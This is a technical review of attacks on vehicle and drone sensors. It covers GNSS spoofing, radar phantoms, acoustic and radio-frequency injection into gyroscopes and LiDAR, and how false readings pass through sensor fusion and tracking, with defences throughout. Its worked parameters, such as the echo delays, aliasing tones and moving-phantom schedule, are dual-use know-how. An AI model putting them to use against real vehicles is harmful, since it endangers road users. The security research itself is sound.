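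The receiver needs only a rough idea of the time to apply that rule, not sub-second accuracy, which leaves it open to replay. A genuine message that arrives one microsecond late still has a valid tag, but the delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance to the satellite. OSNMA authenticates the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can relay the whole set of signals or, with more technical difficulty, copy the authentic messages onto signals with false timing.

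OSNMA also can't stop jamming, and it covers only Galileo. A receiver that combines Galileo with unauthenticated GPS signals still needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. Encrypting the ranging code, as is done for military signals, makes false timing much harder to generate, but an attacker can still record and retransmit the encrypted signal.

### Checking direction and movement

A receiver with two antennas can detect false GPS signals from a single transmitter because they all arrive from one direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. GPS's main civilian signal has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, so if the antennas are 9.5 centimetres apart, a signal travelling along the line between them reaches one antenna half a wave before the other. A signal arriving at right angles to that line reaches both at once. Signals from one transmitter therefore all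 show the same difference between the antennas, instead of the range of differences that real satellites produce.

Using an antenna array to check the direction signals arrive from also works against replay, because the check doesn't depend on the content of the signal. More elaborate arrays can also reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. An attacker could respond by using several transmitters in different places, but this makes the attack more complicated and easier to find. In cities, reflections from buildings disturb the direction measurement, so the receiver has to tolerate some disagreement. A small drone may not have room for an array.

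Another check compares GNSS with the IMU, which doesn't use radio. It exposes sudden jumps, but a slow change can stay hidden within the IMU's own errors. A constant acceleration error e produces a position error of

½et²

after t seconds. Take a cheap sensor with an error of 0.05 metres per second squared (again an invented number). The position error is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. An attacker who shifts the position by 10 centimetres a second moves it 1 metre in 10 seconds and 6 metres in a minute, less than the IMU's own error at both times. Wheel sensors, cameras and LiDAR can narrow that margin considerably, but many drones carry only some of them.

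Inertial sensors are also a poor substitute during a long outage. IATA found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. By the same formula, the cheap sensor would be 81 kilometres off after half an hour. Airliners' inertial systems are far more accurate, and crews can also check them against ground beacons. Nick Careen, IATA's head of safety, warns governments against dismantling those beacons too quickly. He argues in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that aviation shouldn't depend on any single signal.

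The system must also compare the GNSS position with the IMU's estimate before using one to correct the other. Navigation software often uses GNSS to correct the IMU's accumulated error, so a false GNSS position that goes unnoticed for several minutes can corrupt the backup IMU estimate too.

Authorities can also look for the transmitter. GNSS interference usually affects many receivers, so it leaves evidence across a wide area, and monitoring data from several countries helped locate the Baltic sources. But monitoring coverage is uneven, and *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the US aviation regulator had no defined way to detect all such radio threats in real time.

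### How a car radar measures distance

Most car radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily, then drops back and starts again. Each rise is a *sweep* or *chirp*. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies is larger for objects farther away. This gap is the *beat frequency*, f_b, and the rate at which the transmitted frequency rises is the *sweep slope*, S.

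An echo from distance R returns after 2R/c seconds, and in that time the transmitted frequency has risen by S × 2R/c. Rearranging gives

R = c·f_b/(2S)

Suppose a radar's frequency rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond and the beat frequency is 3 megahertz. The distance is then

(300,000,000 × 3,000,000) / (2 × 15,000,000,000,000) = 30 metres

which is how far away the stationary vehicle was in the earlier example with three sensors. To make the vehicle appear at 42 metres, an attacker would have to produce a beat frequency of 4.2 megahertz, which corresponds to an echo arriving 80 nanoseconds later.

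The radar finds an object's speed by comparing successive sweeps. A moving object is at a slightly different distance in each sweep, which changes the phase of the echo (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). Car radars use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, so they can measure movements of a fraction of a millimetre. A false echo therefore needs the right delay and the right change of phase from sweep to sweep. Otherwise the false object's measured speed won't match the way its distance changes, and the tracking software may reject it.

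### Adding, moving and masking a target

To create a phantom, the attacker transmits a copy of the victim's sweep with a chosen delay. The radar mixes this copy with its own signal and calculates a distance from the resulting beat frequency as usual. As with LiDAR, the attacker must predict the next sweep to make the phantom appear closer to the sensor than the attacker is.

To mask a real object, an attacker raises the background level around its echo. Radar software decides whether an echo is real by comparing it with the background level at nearby distances. If the attacker's sweep rises at a slightly different rate from the victim's, the beat frequency of the attacker's signal keeps changing and its energy spreads over many distances. The real echo then no longer stands out enough for the software to report it. The attacker can make an object appear to move by masking the real echo and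 adding a false one elsewhere.

The attacker has an advantage in signal strength because a false signal travels only one way, while a radar echo has to travel out and back. When the distance doubles, the echo from an ordinary object becomes 16 times weaker, but the attacker's signal becomes only 4 times weaker. Direction is more of a constraint, because car radars compare signals across several antennas to find the angle of an echo. A phantom object therefore appears in the direction of the attacker's transmitter. An attacker at the roadside would struggle to put a phantom in the middle of the lane unless the road curved towards them, but an attacker driving ahead of the victim could do it more easily.

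### MadRadar and the unknown sweep

Most earlier radar-spoofing experiments assumed that the attacker already knew the victim's sweep. *MadRadar* (2024), by David Hunt, Miroslav Pajic and colleagues at Duke University, removed that assumption. Their system listens to an unfamiliar radar, estimates its sweep in less than a quarter of a second, and then generates matching signals that can add, remove or move objects in the victim radar's detections.

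The attack is black-box with respect to the radar's settings, but the attacker must know how this type of radar works. The researchers demonstrated it with a real-time prototype built on programmable radios and measured its effect on the radar's detections. They didn't show a production car braking for a phantom object or driving into a vehicle hidden from its radar.

One defence is to change the radar's sweep unpredictably. MadRadar needs about a quarter of a second to estimate the sweep, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres, so the delay barely hinders an attack on a radar that always uses the same sweep. If the radar changes its sweep several times a second, each estimate is out of date before the attacker can use it. Some radars already vary their sweeps to avoid interference from other cars.

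Random sweeps don't help much against an attacker who reflects the radar's own signal. *mmSpoof* (2023), by Rohith Reddy Vennam and colleagues, used an electronic reflector that shifts the frequency of the victim's signal before sending it back. The returned signal follows the sweep however the radar varies it, and the frequency shift changes the apparent distance and speed. The researchers tested this on commercial radars in realistic driving conditions. As with relayed GNSS signals, the defence fails largely because the signal is genuine. The passive tags in *MetaWave* also return the radar's own signal, but without electronics.

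### Comparing the demands on the attacker

Xu and colleagues sorted spoofing equipment by cost. Their figures are several years old, but they give an idea of the relative difficulty of spoofing GPS and radar. One GPS study used a pen-sized transmitter that cost $223 and worked from 40 metres away, while professional GPS simulators cost $20,000 to $50,000. Every radar spoofer in their survey cost more than $1,000 and was too bulky to count as portable.

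| | GNSS | Car radar |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to imitate | Public, and the same for every receiver | Differs between radars, and has to be measured on the spot or reflected |
| Attacker's position | Anywhere within radio range of the antenna | Within the radar's view, in the direction of the false object |
| Effect of a 10-nanosecond error | 3 metres in one pseudorange | 1.5 metres in the object's distance |
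| Equipment cost in Xu and colleagues' survey | From $100–1,000 upwards | Over $1,000 |
| Others affected | Potentially every receiver in range | Mainly the targeted radar |
| Evidence | Years of interference in and around conflict zones, plus experiments | Experiments |

A GNSS attacker can prepare everything in advance because the signal format is the same for every victim, but a radar attacker has to respond to a particular car within a fraction of a second while keeping the transmitter aimed at it. However, a radar attack disturbs few bystanders, so a monitoring network like the one that traced the Baltic interference would be less likely to detect it.

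## Sound and electromagnetic interference

Laser pulses and false radar echoes fool sensors built to receive those kinds of signal, but sensors also respond to some signals they weren't designed to measure. A loud tone can make a gyroscope report a rotation that isn't happening, and a radio transmitter can erase the points in a LiDAR scan. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks, mostly from a few metres away or less.

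### How an outside signal gets into a reading

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe a sensor as a chain of stages. A transducer turns the physical quantity into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the result and outputs numbers. With an attacker present, each stage can be written as

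xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ + hᵢ(aᵢ))

where xᵢ is the signal entering stage i, fᵢ is what the stage does to it, nᵢ is ordinary noise and aᵢ is the attacker's sound, light or radio wave. The function hᵢ describes how that outside signal leaks in, for example how well a wire picks up radio waves. Nobody designs hᵢ on purpose, and data sheets don't list it.

The attacker has to get a signal into the sensor pipeline, and the signal must still look like a reading after the later stages. Each step of the attack relies on the one before it, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one step.

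Yan and colleagues also argue that the model can predict attacks. Every step of a 2017 attack on accelerometers had already appeared in published work on microphones and gyroscopes, though that is easy to see in hindsight. Yan and colleagues also predicted that sound could be used against magnetometers, the sensors in electronic compasses. Five years later, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still listed magnetometers among the unexplored targets in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*.

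### Resonance

The gyroscopes in most drones and phones are chips with microscopic moving parts. A mass on silicon springs vibrates constantly, and when the chip rotates, the mass also moves sideways. The chip calculates how fast it is turning from this sideways movement. An accelerometer contains a similar mass, which shifts when the chip speeds up or slows down.

A mass on a spring has a natural frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, as they do on a child's swing. Sound is a series of regular pushes, and if its frequency matches the mass's natural frequency, the mass swings as though the chip were turning. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), this frequency is generally above 20,000 cycles a second (20 kHz) for gyroscopes, which is too high for people to hear.

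A steady tone makes a gyroscope's reading swing between positive and negative values, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains. The false rotations cancel out over time, so the tone can disrupt a machine but can't turn it in a chosen direction.

### How a fast vibration looks slow

Attackers get more control from *aliasing*, an error that occurs when a converter samples a vibration too slowly to follow it. The vibration then appears at a false frequency:

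fₐ = |f − k·fₛ|

where f is the true frequency, fₛ is the number of samples a second, and k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. If a part vibrates at 5,001 Hz and the converter takes 1,000 samples a second, k is 5 and the false frequency is

|5,001 − 5 × 1,000| = 1 Hz

The part completes five full cycles and one thousandth of another between consecutive samples. Only the extra thousandth shows up in the samples, so they trace one cycle per second. The software therefore receives the same readings that a gentle sway would produce.

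The low frequency matters because a drone can't respond to a false vibration of hundreds of hertz. Xiao and colleagues note that flight controllers are immune to most false oscillations faster than about 5 Hz, but a controller will try to correct a 1 Hz sway.

With a converter taking 1,000 samples a second, a tone at exactly 5,000 Hz causes every sample to measure the vibrating part at the same point in its cycle, so the gyroscope reports a constant false rotation. This is more dangerous than an oscillating reading because the error in the machine's estimated direction keeps growing. It is also hard to sustain, because the attacker has to watch the effect and keep adjusting the sound. If the converter actually takes 1,000.1 samples a second, the same tone appears as a 0.5 Hz signal and the false rotation reverses every second.

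### From crashing drones to steering toy cars

In 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on a drone. They built a drone that used gyroscope readings to stay level, and it crashed when they played sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency. They didn't control where the drone went.

Two years later, Timothy Trippel and colleagues gained control over the output of accelerometers. *Light Commands* (2020) attributes this control to aliasing and to *clipping*, in which an amplifier cuts off the peaks of a signal too strong for it. If the amplifier cuts one side of the wave more than the other, the average is no longer zero, and the sensor reports a constant acceleration. Trippel's team used sound to drive a toy car normally steered by tilting a phone, even though the phone lay still.

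*Injected and Delivered* (2018), by Yazhou Tu and colleagues, extended this control to gyroscopes. Nashimoto and colleagues then attacked software that combines a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer to estimate which way up a device is. Spoofing one sensor could be enough to distort the estimate, because the software sometimes relies mainly on that sensor.

### Camera stabilisers

Many cameras use motion sensors to cancel out shaking. In a 2021 attack called *Poltergeist*, Xiaoyu Ji and colleagues used sound to make a phone's stabiliser correct for movement that wasn't happening. The correction blurred the image, and object detectors misread it. Xu and colleagues point out that the false motion reading causes harm through a camera that is otherwise working normally.

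Drones often carry their camera on a *gimbal*, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to swing the gimbal of a drone that was following a person. The sudden shift in the image often made the tracking software follow someone else nearby. An attacker could use this to lead another person's drone away or to escape a drone that is following them.

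In simulated attacks on two gimbals and five tracking programs, the software switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost both targets in another 18.6%. One program, SORT, failed in about 95% of trials under attack, but it also failed in 24% with no attack and 75% with simulated gusts of wind, so its failure rate alone is weak evidence of the attack's effect. Its switching rate is better evidence, since it was 56 to 59% under attack, compared with 11% with no attack and zero in the wind.

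Programs that recognise a target by its appearance were easier to divert than programs that rely on its movement. After the camera swung, the appearance-based programs locked on to the other person, whereas a simpler program might have lost both people. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second helped because the image shifted less between frames.

The attack succeeded in 95.5% of tests on a real commercial drone, a figure that combines three set-ups. In flight, the sound came from a small device attached to the gimbal's housing. The researchers tested a loudspeaker at a distance from the gimbal only with the drone on a bench. The main version of the attack therefore requires someone to tamper with the drone beforehand, perhaps while posing as a technician. The attacker also needs an identical gimbal to study, a motion sensor on the victim's gimbal, and live positions for the drone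 and both people, but doesn't need to know which tracking program the drone runs.

### Wires as antennas

Any wire in a circuit can pick up radio waves, and it does so best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. A 10-centimetre wire responds most strongly to a wavelength of 40 centimetres, which corresponds to a frequency of about 750 MHz.

A sensor that takes a few thousand samples a second might be expected to average out such a fast signal. It often doesn't, because real amplifiers slightly distort what passes through them. If the input is v, the output is roughly

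c₁v + c₂v²

where c₁ is the intended amplification and c₂ is the small distortion. For a wave of height A, the first term averages zero over a cycle, but the second averages c₂A²/2. The radio wave therefore becomes a constant false voltage, which the sensor can't distinguish from a real one. Doubling the height of the wave makes the error four times as large.

*Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 papers, separates attacks that disrupt a device from those that control it. To disrupt a sensor, an attacker needs only a roughly suitable frequency and enough power. To control it, the attacker may also need to match the sensor's internal timing and deliver a particular voltage. The delivered voltage changes with distance and angle, so precise control often works only on a stationary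 target.

### PhantomLiDAR

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a 50-watt transmitter to test radio interference on five commercial LiDARs. Some of their attacks exploited the LiDAR's safety features. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, power supply and motor, and may discard its data or shut down if it detects a fault, partly because a laser stuck in one position could injure someone's eyes. Interference with these monitors can trigger the same response, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate a laser echo.

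Attackers could also interfere with the lidar circuit that receives the echoes. Carefully timed signals added more than 16,000 false points to one scan, compared with about 3,000 in earlier laser attacks on the same lidar model. Simpler interference shifted points by about 10 centimetres, but all five detection programs tested on the distorted data kept at least 92% of their normal accuracy.

Making a car disappear was more effective:

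| Test | Distance from LiDAR | Was the LiDAR moving? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a car | Up to 5.5 m | No | Car not detected |
| Hiding the attacker's car while driving close to the victim | Within about 4 m | Yes, below 10 km/h | Hidden in 436 of 500 frames |
| Hiding the attacker's parked car while the victim turned | Within 4 m | Yes, below 10 km/h | Hidden in 167 of 200 frames |
| Shutting down the LiDAR | 30–50 cm, depending on the model | No | LiDAR needed a restart |

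The moving tests are less extensive than they may seem from the number of frames, because the frames came from only five runs of each kind. The tests used one older Velodyne LiDAR and a detector with no camera or radar input. Jin and colleagues haven't tested the attack on a commercial self-driving car.

The 5.5-metre range is too short for the junction described earlier. If the transmitter were in the stationary vehicle beyond the line, the approaching car would come within range only after passing the last point for an emergency stop, 12 metres away. Radio power density falls with the square of the distance, so reaching 32 metres with the same antenna would take about 34 times the power, or 1,700 watts. An attacker in the next lane could stay close enough for 50 watts to work, but nobody has shown that this attack is possible at 50 km/h.

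### Interference with cameras and drones

Data is also vulnerable as it leaves a sensor. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Qinhong Jiang and colleagues disrupted camera images on the link from the image sensor to the processor. *GhostShot* (2025) manipulated images from CCD cameras, which use an older type of image sensor.

Joon-Ha Jang and colleagues took a similar approach to drones in 2023, interfering with the wiring that carries readings from the IMU to the flight computer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the wiring is a better target than the IMU itself because the conductors inside the chip are too small to pick up ordinary radio waves well. Jiang and colleagues class Jang's attack as disruption. Other researchers did take control of the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces, but only from 15 centimetres or less.

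### What blocks the interference

**Shielding** keeps the signal out. Foam or cloth around a motion sensor absorbs sound, and a metal case reflects radio waves. Foam does less against a device like the one in *Banshee*, which shakes the housing directly. Jiang and colleagues rate metal shielding as weak because an attacker can transmit more power. But good shielding can reduce the power that gets through by a factor of 10,000, so an attack that needs 50 watts without shielding would need 500,000 watts with it. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker with equipment in a car, provided the signal can't get in through cables or openings.

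**Filtering** removes frequencies that the sensor doesn't need. The filter has to come before the converter, because once the 5,001 Hz vibration has become a 1 Hz signal, no filter can separate it from real movement. Trippel and colleagues found that the filters in many accelerometers let through too much of the unwanted vibration. A filter also can't undo clipping from an earlier stage.

**Randomised sampling** stops the attacker from exploiting aliasing. A 5,001 Hz vibration repeats every 0.2 milliseconds. If the converter randomly shifts the time of each sample by up to that much, it measures the vibration at random points in its cycle, and the smooth false sway turns into noise. A real 1 Hz movement hardly changes in 0.2 milliseconds, so its reading stays almost the same. The attacker can no longer steer the drone, but the noise may still be strong enough to disrupt it.

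Redundant sensors help if they resonate at different frequencies. A tone that shakes one gyroscope then doesn't affect the other, and the attack can be detected because their readings disagree. Two copies of the same model offer much less protection. Even with different models, the system can't determine which gyroscope is wrong if it has only two, and an attacker could play two tones at once. Xiao and colleagues propose putting several differently tuned masses inside one accelerometer, which would avoid redesigning the drone's circuit board. None of these measures protects against radio interference that reaches the wiring of all the sensors.

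Few of these defences have been tried against radio interference on real products. Jiang and colleagues complain that attack papers tend to list defences briefly at the end without testing them, which makes the problem look closer to solved than it is.

### Why most attacks stay in the laboratory

The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found for sound attacks on sensors other than microphones is 7.7 metres. In the *Banshee* simulations, the drone flew 10 metres above the pedestrians. The simulations added the gimbal's movement directly, so they didn't test whether sound from the ground would be loud enough to cause that movement.

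Extending the range is difficult. Moving a loudspeaker from 10 centimetres to 10 metres away from the sensor reduces the sound power reaching it by a factor of 10,000, and air also absorbs some of the ultrasound. Turning up the power can produce audible noise and endanger people nearby. A more focused beam would help, but the attacker would then have to keep it on a moving drone.

Some radio interference attacks work without precise alignment, although Xiao and colleagues give the need for it as one reason for the short range. In *PhantomLiDAR*, an antenna pointed 35 degrees to one side could still hide a car, at least from 1 metre away. Cost wasn't a major obstacle either, since equipment costing less than $200 reproduced every effect except the false points. An attacker who can buy the same sensor model and experiment on it can easily find a frequency that works.

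Distance is the more general obstacle, though researchers don't know exactly how much it limits attacks. Jiang and colleagues found that most radio attacks still require physical access or a transmitter close to the target. Many papers say that a stronger amplifier would extend the range, but few test this, and differences in equipment make the published distances hard to compare. In the late 1990s, researchers were already studying how transmitters of a kilowatt or more could disrupt or destroy civilian electronics. An attacker with such a transmitter might stop a robotaxi from much farther away than 5 metres, but would probably affect other electronics nearby and have little control over what the car's sensors reported.

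## How a false reading becomes a wrong action

An attacker who hides a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR for one scan has changed a measurement, but the car may still brake in time. The error has to pass through sensor fusion, tracking, prediction and planning before it affects how the car moves, and each stage can remove, reduce or amplify it.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* and found that researchers had measured an attack's effect on the vehicle's driving, real or simulated, in only about a quarter of cases. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the figure was 7%. All the drone attack papers that the survey used for comparison measured the effect on the vehicle. Shen and colleagues also ran stop-sign attacks in simulated drives with 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that the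 results for the detector and for the whole car often contradicted each other.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews papers in which an attack on a learned component made the vehicle itself misbehave. The researchers narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers. They excluded attacks that disable a sensor without involving a learned model, so the total number of system-level demonstrations is somewhat higher.

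### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues built a *System Error Propagation Graph* to trace how the attacks in the 121 papers they surveyed affect a vehicle, from its sensors to its behavior on the road. Each node is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow gives a condition that the error must meet to reach the next node. These conditions depend mainly on three attributes.

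| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker can't control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error but often misses | The attacker reliably produces the intended error |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | It affects several frames, with gaps | It appears in every frame |
| Distance from the victim | Close enough to need an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to matter directly |

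An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames produces an error with at most the middle level of continuity, which is enough to corrupt tracking. An error needs the highest level to corrupt prediction, but tracking can raise it to that level by filling gaps between detections. Only a close error can cause hard braking or a collision, although prediction can make a more distant error count as close.

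Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen other researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each measure. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The arrows carry no probabilities, so a graph can show which steps an attack needs but not how often they would all succeed.

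### Why a distant phantom can work better than a near one

An attacker could try to make a car brake hard by placing a phantom vehicle directly in front of it. Zhang and colleagues consider this difficult against modern LiDARs, particularly within 5 metres. A real vehicle that close returns a dense cloud of points across a wide angle, while a laser spoofer can add only a limited number of points in a narrow sector.

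The attacker could instead create a phantom farther away and make it move. For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with a phantom 28 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side. The LiDAR scans ten times a second, and the attacker shifts the phantom 15 centimetres towards the car's lane with each scan. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of 1.5 metres a second. The prediction software extends that movement and predicts that the phantom will be in the lane in two seconds, just as the car arrives. The planner brakes, although no false point has appeared in front of the car.

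Prediction has enlarged a 15-centimetre error to 3 metres. It would also enlarge the attacker's mistakes, so the phantom has to move smoothly from scan to scan. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

This route was worked out from published results, and the attack was not built. The later steps have some experimental support. The painted parked car that seemed to drift sideways often caused hard braking, though only with camera-based detectors and in selected scenes.

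Complete driving software may also stop a false reading from causing a wrong action. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor themselves and treat the result as equivalent to a car's full software. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's tracked path before predicting from it, and may not predict a path for an object that is barely moving. Researchers have attacked its neural predictor, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo uses that predictor only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it mainly assumes that vehicles follow their lanes.

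### What tracking remembers

A tracker usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it, which makes hiding attacks harder. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can fool a camera detector in up to 98% of frames and still not affect tracking. At 30 frames a second, a detector fooled in 98% of frames would find the object every 1.7 seconds on average. A tracker that keeps lost objects for two seconds would often still have it.

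At the junction described earlier, the attacker has to hide the stationary vehicle while the car approaches from 32 metres away to 12 metres away. If the car has already detected the vehicle and keeps that detection in memory for two seconds, it will travel another 28 metres before the detection is dropped. The attack would then have to start when the car is at least 60 metres from the vehicle.

Tracking also has weaknesses. In a recorded drive, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it discarded the original car along with its history. The new object didn't yet have enough history for a prediction, so the software predicted no path for a vehicle that the detector was still finding in every frame.

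In another experiment, the researchers shifted the recording car's estimated position by less than a metre. Every other vehicle then seemed to be in the wrong place, and the software predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car. The researchers made both changes in software and present them as demonstrations of the idea. It is still an open question whether a sticker or a false GNSS signal could cause the same errors on a moving car.

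### How fusion weighs a false position

A car that estimates its position from several sources gives more weight to the more certain ones. For GNSS and LiDAR, the standard formula is

x̂ = (x_G/σ_G² + x_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_G² + 1/σ_L²)

where x_G and x_L are the positions from GNSS and LiDAR, σ_G and σ_L are their uncertainties, and x̂ is the combined estimate.

Suppose GNSS has an uncertainty of 1 metre and LiDAR 0.1 metres. The weights are then 1 and 100. If an attacker moves the GNSS position by 5 metres, the combined estimate moves by 5 × 1/101 metres, or about 5 centimetres. Now suppose the car enters a stretch of road with few landmarks, and the LiDAR's uncertainty rises to 1 metre. The two weights are then equal, so the same false signal moves the estimate by 2.5 metres.

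Navigation software usually rejects readings that look too far off, but this test also weakens as uncertainty rises. If the limit is three times the expected disagreement between the sources, √(σ_G² + σ_L²), the test rejects GNSS errors above about 3.0 metres in the first case and 4.2 metres in the second. The largest error the test accepts moves the estimate by 3 centimetres in the first case and 2.1 metres in the second.

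Real systems also carry the previous estimate forward and compare new readings with it. Once false signals have pulled the estimate far enough, the software may reject the correct LiDAR position as an outlier. *Drift with Devil* (2020) calls this a take-over vulnerability, and its FusionRipper attack exploits it. The attacker can't make the estimate uncertain, so they have to wait for a period of high uncertainty and increase the error while it lasts.

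On recordings of real drives, FusionRipper succeeded more than 97% of the time when the goal was to send the car off the road, and 91.3% when the goal was to put it on the wrong side of the road. This is strong evidence against the idea that fusion makes GNSS spoofing harmless. However, the attacker must keep a precise false signal on a moving car, and Zhang and colleagues describe continuous spoofing as the main bottleneck.

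*Drift with Devil* recommends using the camera's lane detection as a fail-safe. If the position estimate puts the car in the middle of its lane while the camera shows it crossing the line, the estimate may be wrong. The attacker would then have to interfere with the camera's lane detection as well.

### When the camera and LiDAR disagree

Object detection that combines several sensors needs a rule for deciding whether an object exists. In a hypothetical example, an attack makes a car's camera miss a vehicle in 90% of frames, while the LiDAR works normally and misses it in 1%. The car misses the vehicle in only 0.9% of frames if it reports an object whenever either sensor detects it, but in about 90% if it requires both sensors to detect it.

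Trusting either sensor makes a car harder to blind but easier to stop with a phantom. The car always accepts a camera phantom if one sensor is enough, but rarely does if the LiDAR has to confirm it.

In many systems, a neural network learns how to combine the sensor data instead of following an explicit rule. The network can depend heavily on one sensor even if nobody designed it to. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a widely used fusion network by one second, the network missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead, even though the camera data was up to date.

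Fusion can therefore defeat an attack or let it through, depending on details that a single-sensor test leaves out. Of the 59 detection and localisation attacks in Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers had tested only 4 against fusion. Khan and colleagues found 7 papers on attacking fusion among the 48 in their review, and in several of those 7 the attack manipulated only one sensor.

### Attacks designed against fusion

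A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, and the 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues exploits this. The same outline in a camera image could come from a vehicle anywhere inside a pyramid that widens with distance from the lens, as long as the vehicle is the right size for its distance. The attacker changes only the LiDAR data, adding false points inside that pyramid but nearer or farther than the real vehicle. The camera image still shows a vehicle in that direction, so the two sensors' data appear consistent, and the system takes the wrong distance from the LiDAR.

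An attacker can also use an object that misleads the camera and LiDAR at once. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Cao and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone that looked damaged. Its shape changed both the camera image and the LiDAR points, and neither detector recognised it. In simulation, the vehicle run by the driving software then hit the cone. The attacker doesn't need to synchronise anything, because both sensors are measuring the same object.

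Khan and colleagues propose and simulate an attack that makes a phantom pedestrian appear in both camera and LiDAR data. The attacker would project an infrared image for the camera and inject false points into the LiDAR, from 10 to 100 metres away. The two signals would have to be synchronised to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, since a car at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. For the simulation, they pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added a realistic cluster of points in the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away.

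The simulation supports only a narrow conclusion. It gave the detector data that closely resembled a real pedestrian, so a detection is unsurprising. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model the camera's infrared filter, how the laser weakens with distance or the timing of LiDAR pulses. They also report no success rate and no run with the false points alone. Without that run, it's unclear how much the camera image contributed to the result. It may have contributed little, because they describe the detector, PointPillars, as working on LiDAR points.

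### Doctored signs and four commercial cars

Evidence from commercial cars is more direct. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four models from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four they tested.

The researchers selected three published attacks that had transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. None of the code was public, so they recreated the attacks after consulting the original developers. They computed each attack on two surrogate models and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The tests therefore covered 30 combinations (3 attacks × 2 surrogate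 models × 5 pairings).

A driver approached each sign three times at 5 mph, in daylight on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

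| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

An attack's success on research models evidently does little to predict which commercial cars it will fool. The attack with the best published record never worked, while the one with the worst record fooled one car every time.

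The low speed favoured the cars. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so they had roughly six times as long to detect each sign as they would on a normal road. Each combination also had only three attempts, and an attack that works 40% of the time would fail all three in about one case in five. Still, 84 failures in 84 attempts make it unlikely that many of the 28 combinations would work that often.

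### What a remembered sign does to the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory every time, and cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after it is last detected.

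This memory makes signs harder to hide, because a single detection during the approach is enough to defeat the attack. If the car has n independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack hides it with probability p each time, then

probability of hiding the sign throughout = pⁿ

With 20 chances and a 90% success rate at each, the attack succeeds only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. An appearing attack needs to work only once. If a false sign fools the car with probability q at each chance, then

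probability of a remembered false sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 chances and a success rate of just 10%, the result is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

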